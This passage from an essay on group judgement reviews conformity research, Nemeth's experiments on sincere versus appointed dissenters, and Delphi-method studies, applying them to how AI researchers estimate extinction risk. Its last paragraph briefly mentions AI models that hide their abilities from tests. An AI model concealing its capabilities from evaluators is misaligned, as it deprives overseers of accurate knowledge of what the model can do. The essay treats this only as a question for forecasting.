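The evidence is less consistent on hard questions. In a study of 90 people that Franzen and Mader discuss, paying for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* mentions mixed results from an attempt to repeat Asch's work with a more ambiguous task. We therefore can't use Asch's percentages to infer how many AI researchers hide their estimates.

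### Real dissenters and appointed ones

If dissenters in a group have no ally, the group could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, whatever that person believes. This seems to protect the advocate from losing status, since disagreeing is their assigned job. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an appointed advocate also preserves the benefits of disagreement, and described the results in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

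In the first experiment, four people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much money an injured person should receive. All of them favoured less than $150,000. Each participant saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups everyone agreed, and in others one person argued for a much larger sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

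People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why their original view was right.

In a second experiment, participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. This time there were three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one agreed with the assigned argument and that another disagreed with it, but didn't know what the third believed. Only a sincere dissenter improved the number or quality of solutions, even though one of the devil's advocates sincerely held the same position and gave the same arguments.

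Nemeth explains this by arguing that role-playing takes no courage and that people engage differently with someone they can't persuade. If so, the assigned role that protects a devil's advocate also makes her less useful. A later paper, *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, agrees that natural dissent works better than contrived dissent. It adds that groups benefit more from dissent when they are socially accepting, and suggests training groups to follow ground rules that make disagreement acceptable.

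Nemeth measured participants' thoughts and solutions, not the accuracy of probability estimates, so a sincere dissenter could make a group think harder about extinction without bringing its estimate closer to the truth. The participants also had no public positions to defend, whereas AI researchers may have argued for the same estimate for years.

The experiments still suggest that an organisation should look for someone who really disagrees before it asks an employee to play devil's advocate. The Catholic Church had used a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints since 1587, but it abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it instead heard from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely believed she was a fraud. Organisers of a meeting on AI catastrophe could invite Gary Marcus to argue that the danger is small, or Yudkowsky if most of the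 guests are optimists.

### Estimating before talking

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed from the 1950s, is meant to collect people's knowledge before they can influence each other. Each person answers a question privately. An organiser then shows everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, without saying who gave which, and asks them to estimate again. After several rounds the organiser takes the final median as the group's answer, so nobody has to agree with it.

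Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, compared an anonymous method with ordinary discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, estimated answers they didn't know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Each group answered ten questions by each method. The anonymous method was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and discussion on 7. If the methods were equally good, the anonymous one would do at least this well about 13% of the time, so this result alone is only weak evidence that it is more accurate.

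In a second experiment, 23 people first estimated alone, then saw the group's anonymous results and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a third estimate. The table shows how the whole group's median changed on the 20 questions.

| Step | More accurate | No change | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Discussion afterwards | 9 | 3 | 8 |

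Discussion worsened the median almost as often as it improved it. Dalkey suspected that the people who talk most have too much influence, although they don't know much more than the others.

A review of later studies, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), provides stronger evidence. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. But according to the review, there is no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods, and laboratory versions differ in important ways from the original idea.

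Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, found that people became significantly more accurate when the organisers added a relevant fact to the anonymous numbers shared between rounds. AI researchers who use the method should therefore exchange reasons as well as percentages. They could do this anonymously, so that people judge an argument before they know whether Christiano or a first-year student wrote it.

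Delphi would also give Omar both numbers he needs. Hanna's first-round answer would be close to her independent impression, and her last answer would be closer to her all-things-considered view. She could also say anonymously that she changed her estimate because of Ruth, which would let the organiser identify shared sources while protecting her from blame.

But researchers can't check an estimate of the chance of extinction against a known answer. If they converge on 30% after three rounds, they may have corrected one another's errors or simply moved towards the middle. Most of them would also have read Yudkowsky and Christiano long before the first round, so even their private answers would not be fully independent. The method should work better on narrower questions that will have an answer within a year or two, such as whether a new test will catch a model that hides its abilities, especially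 if researchers give their estimates before any famous person has commented.
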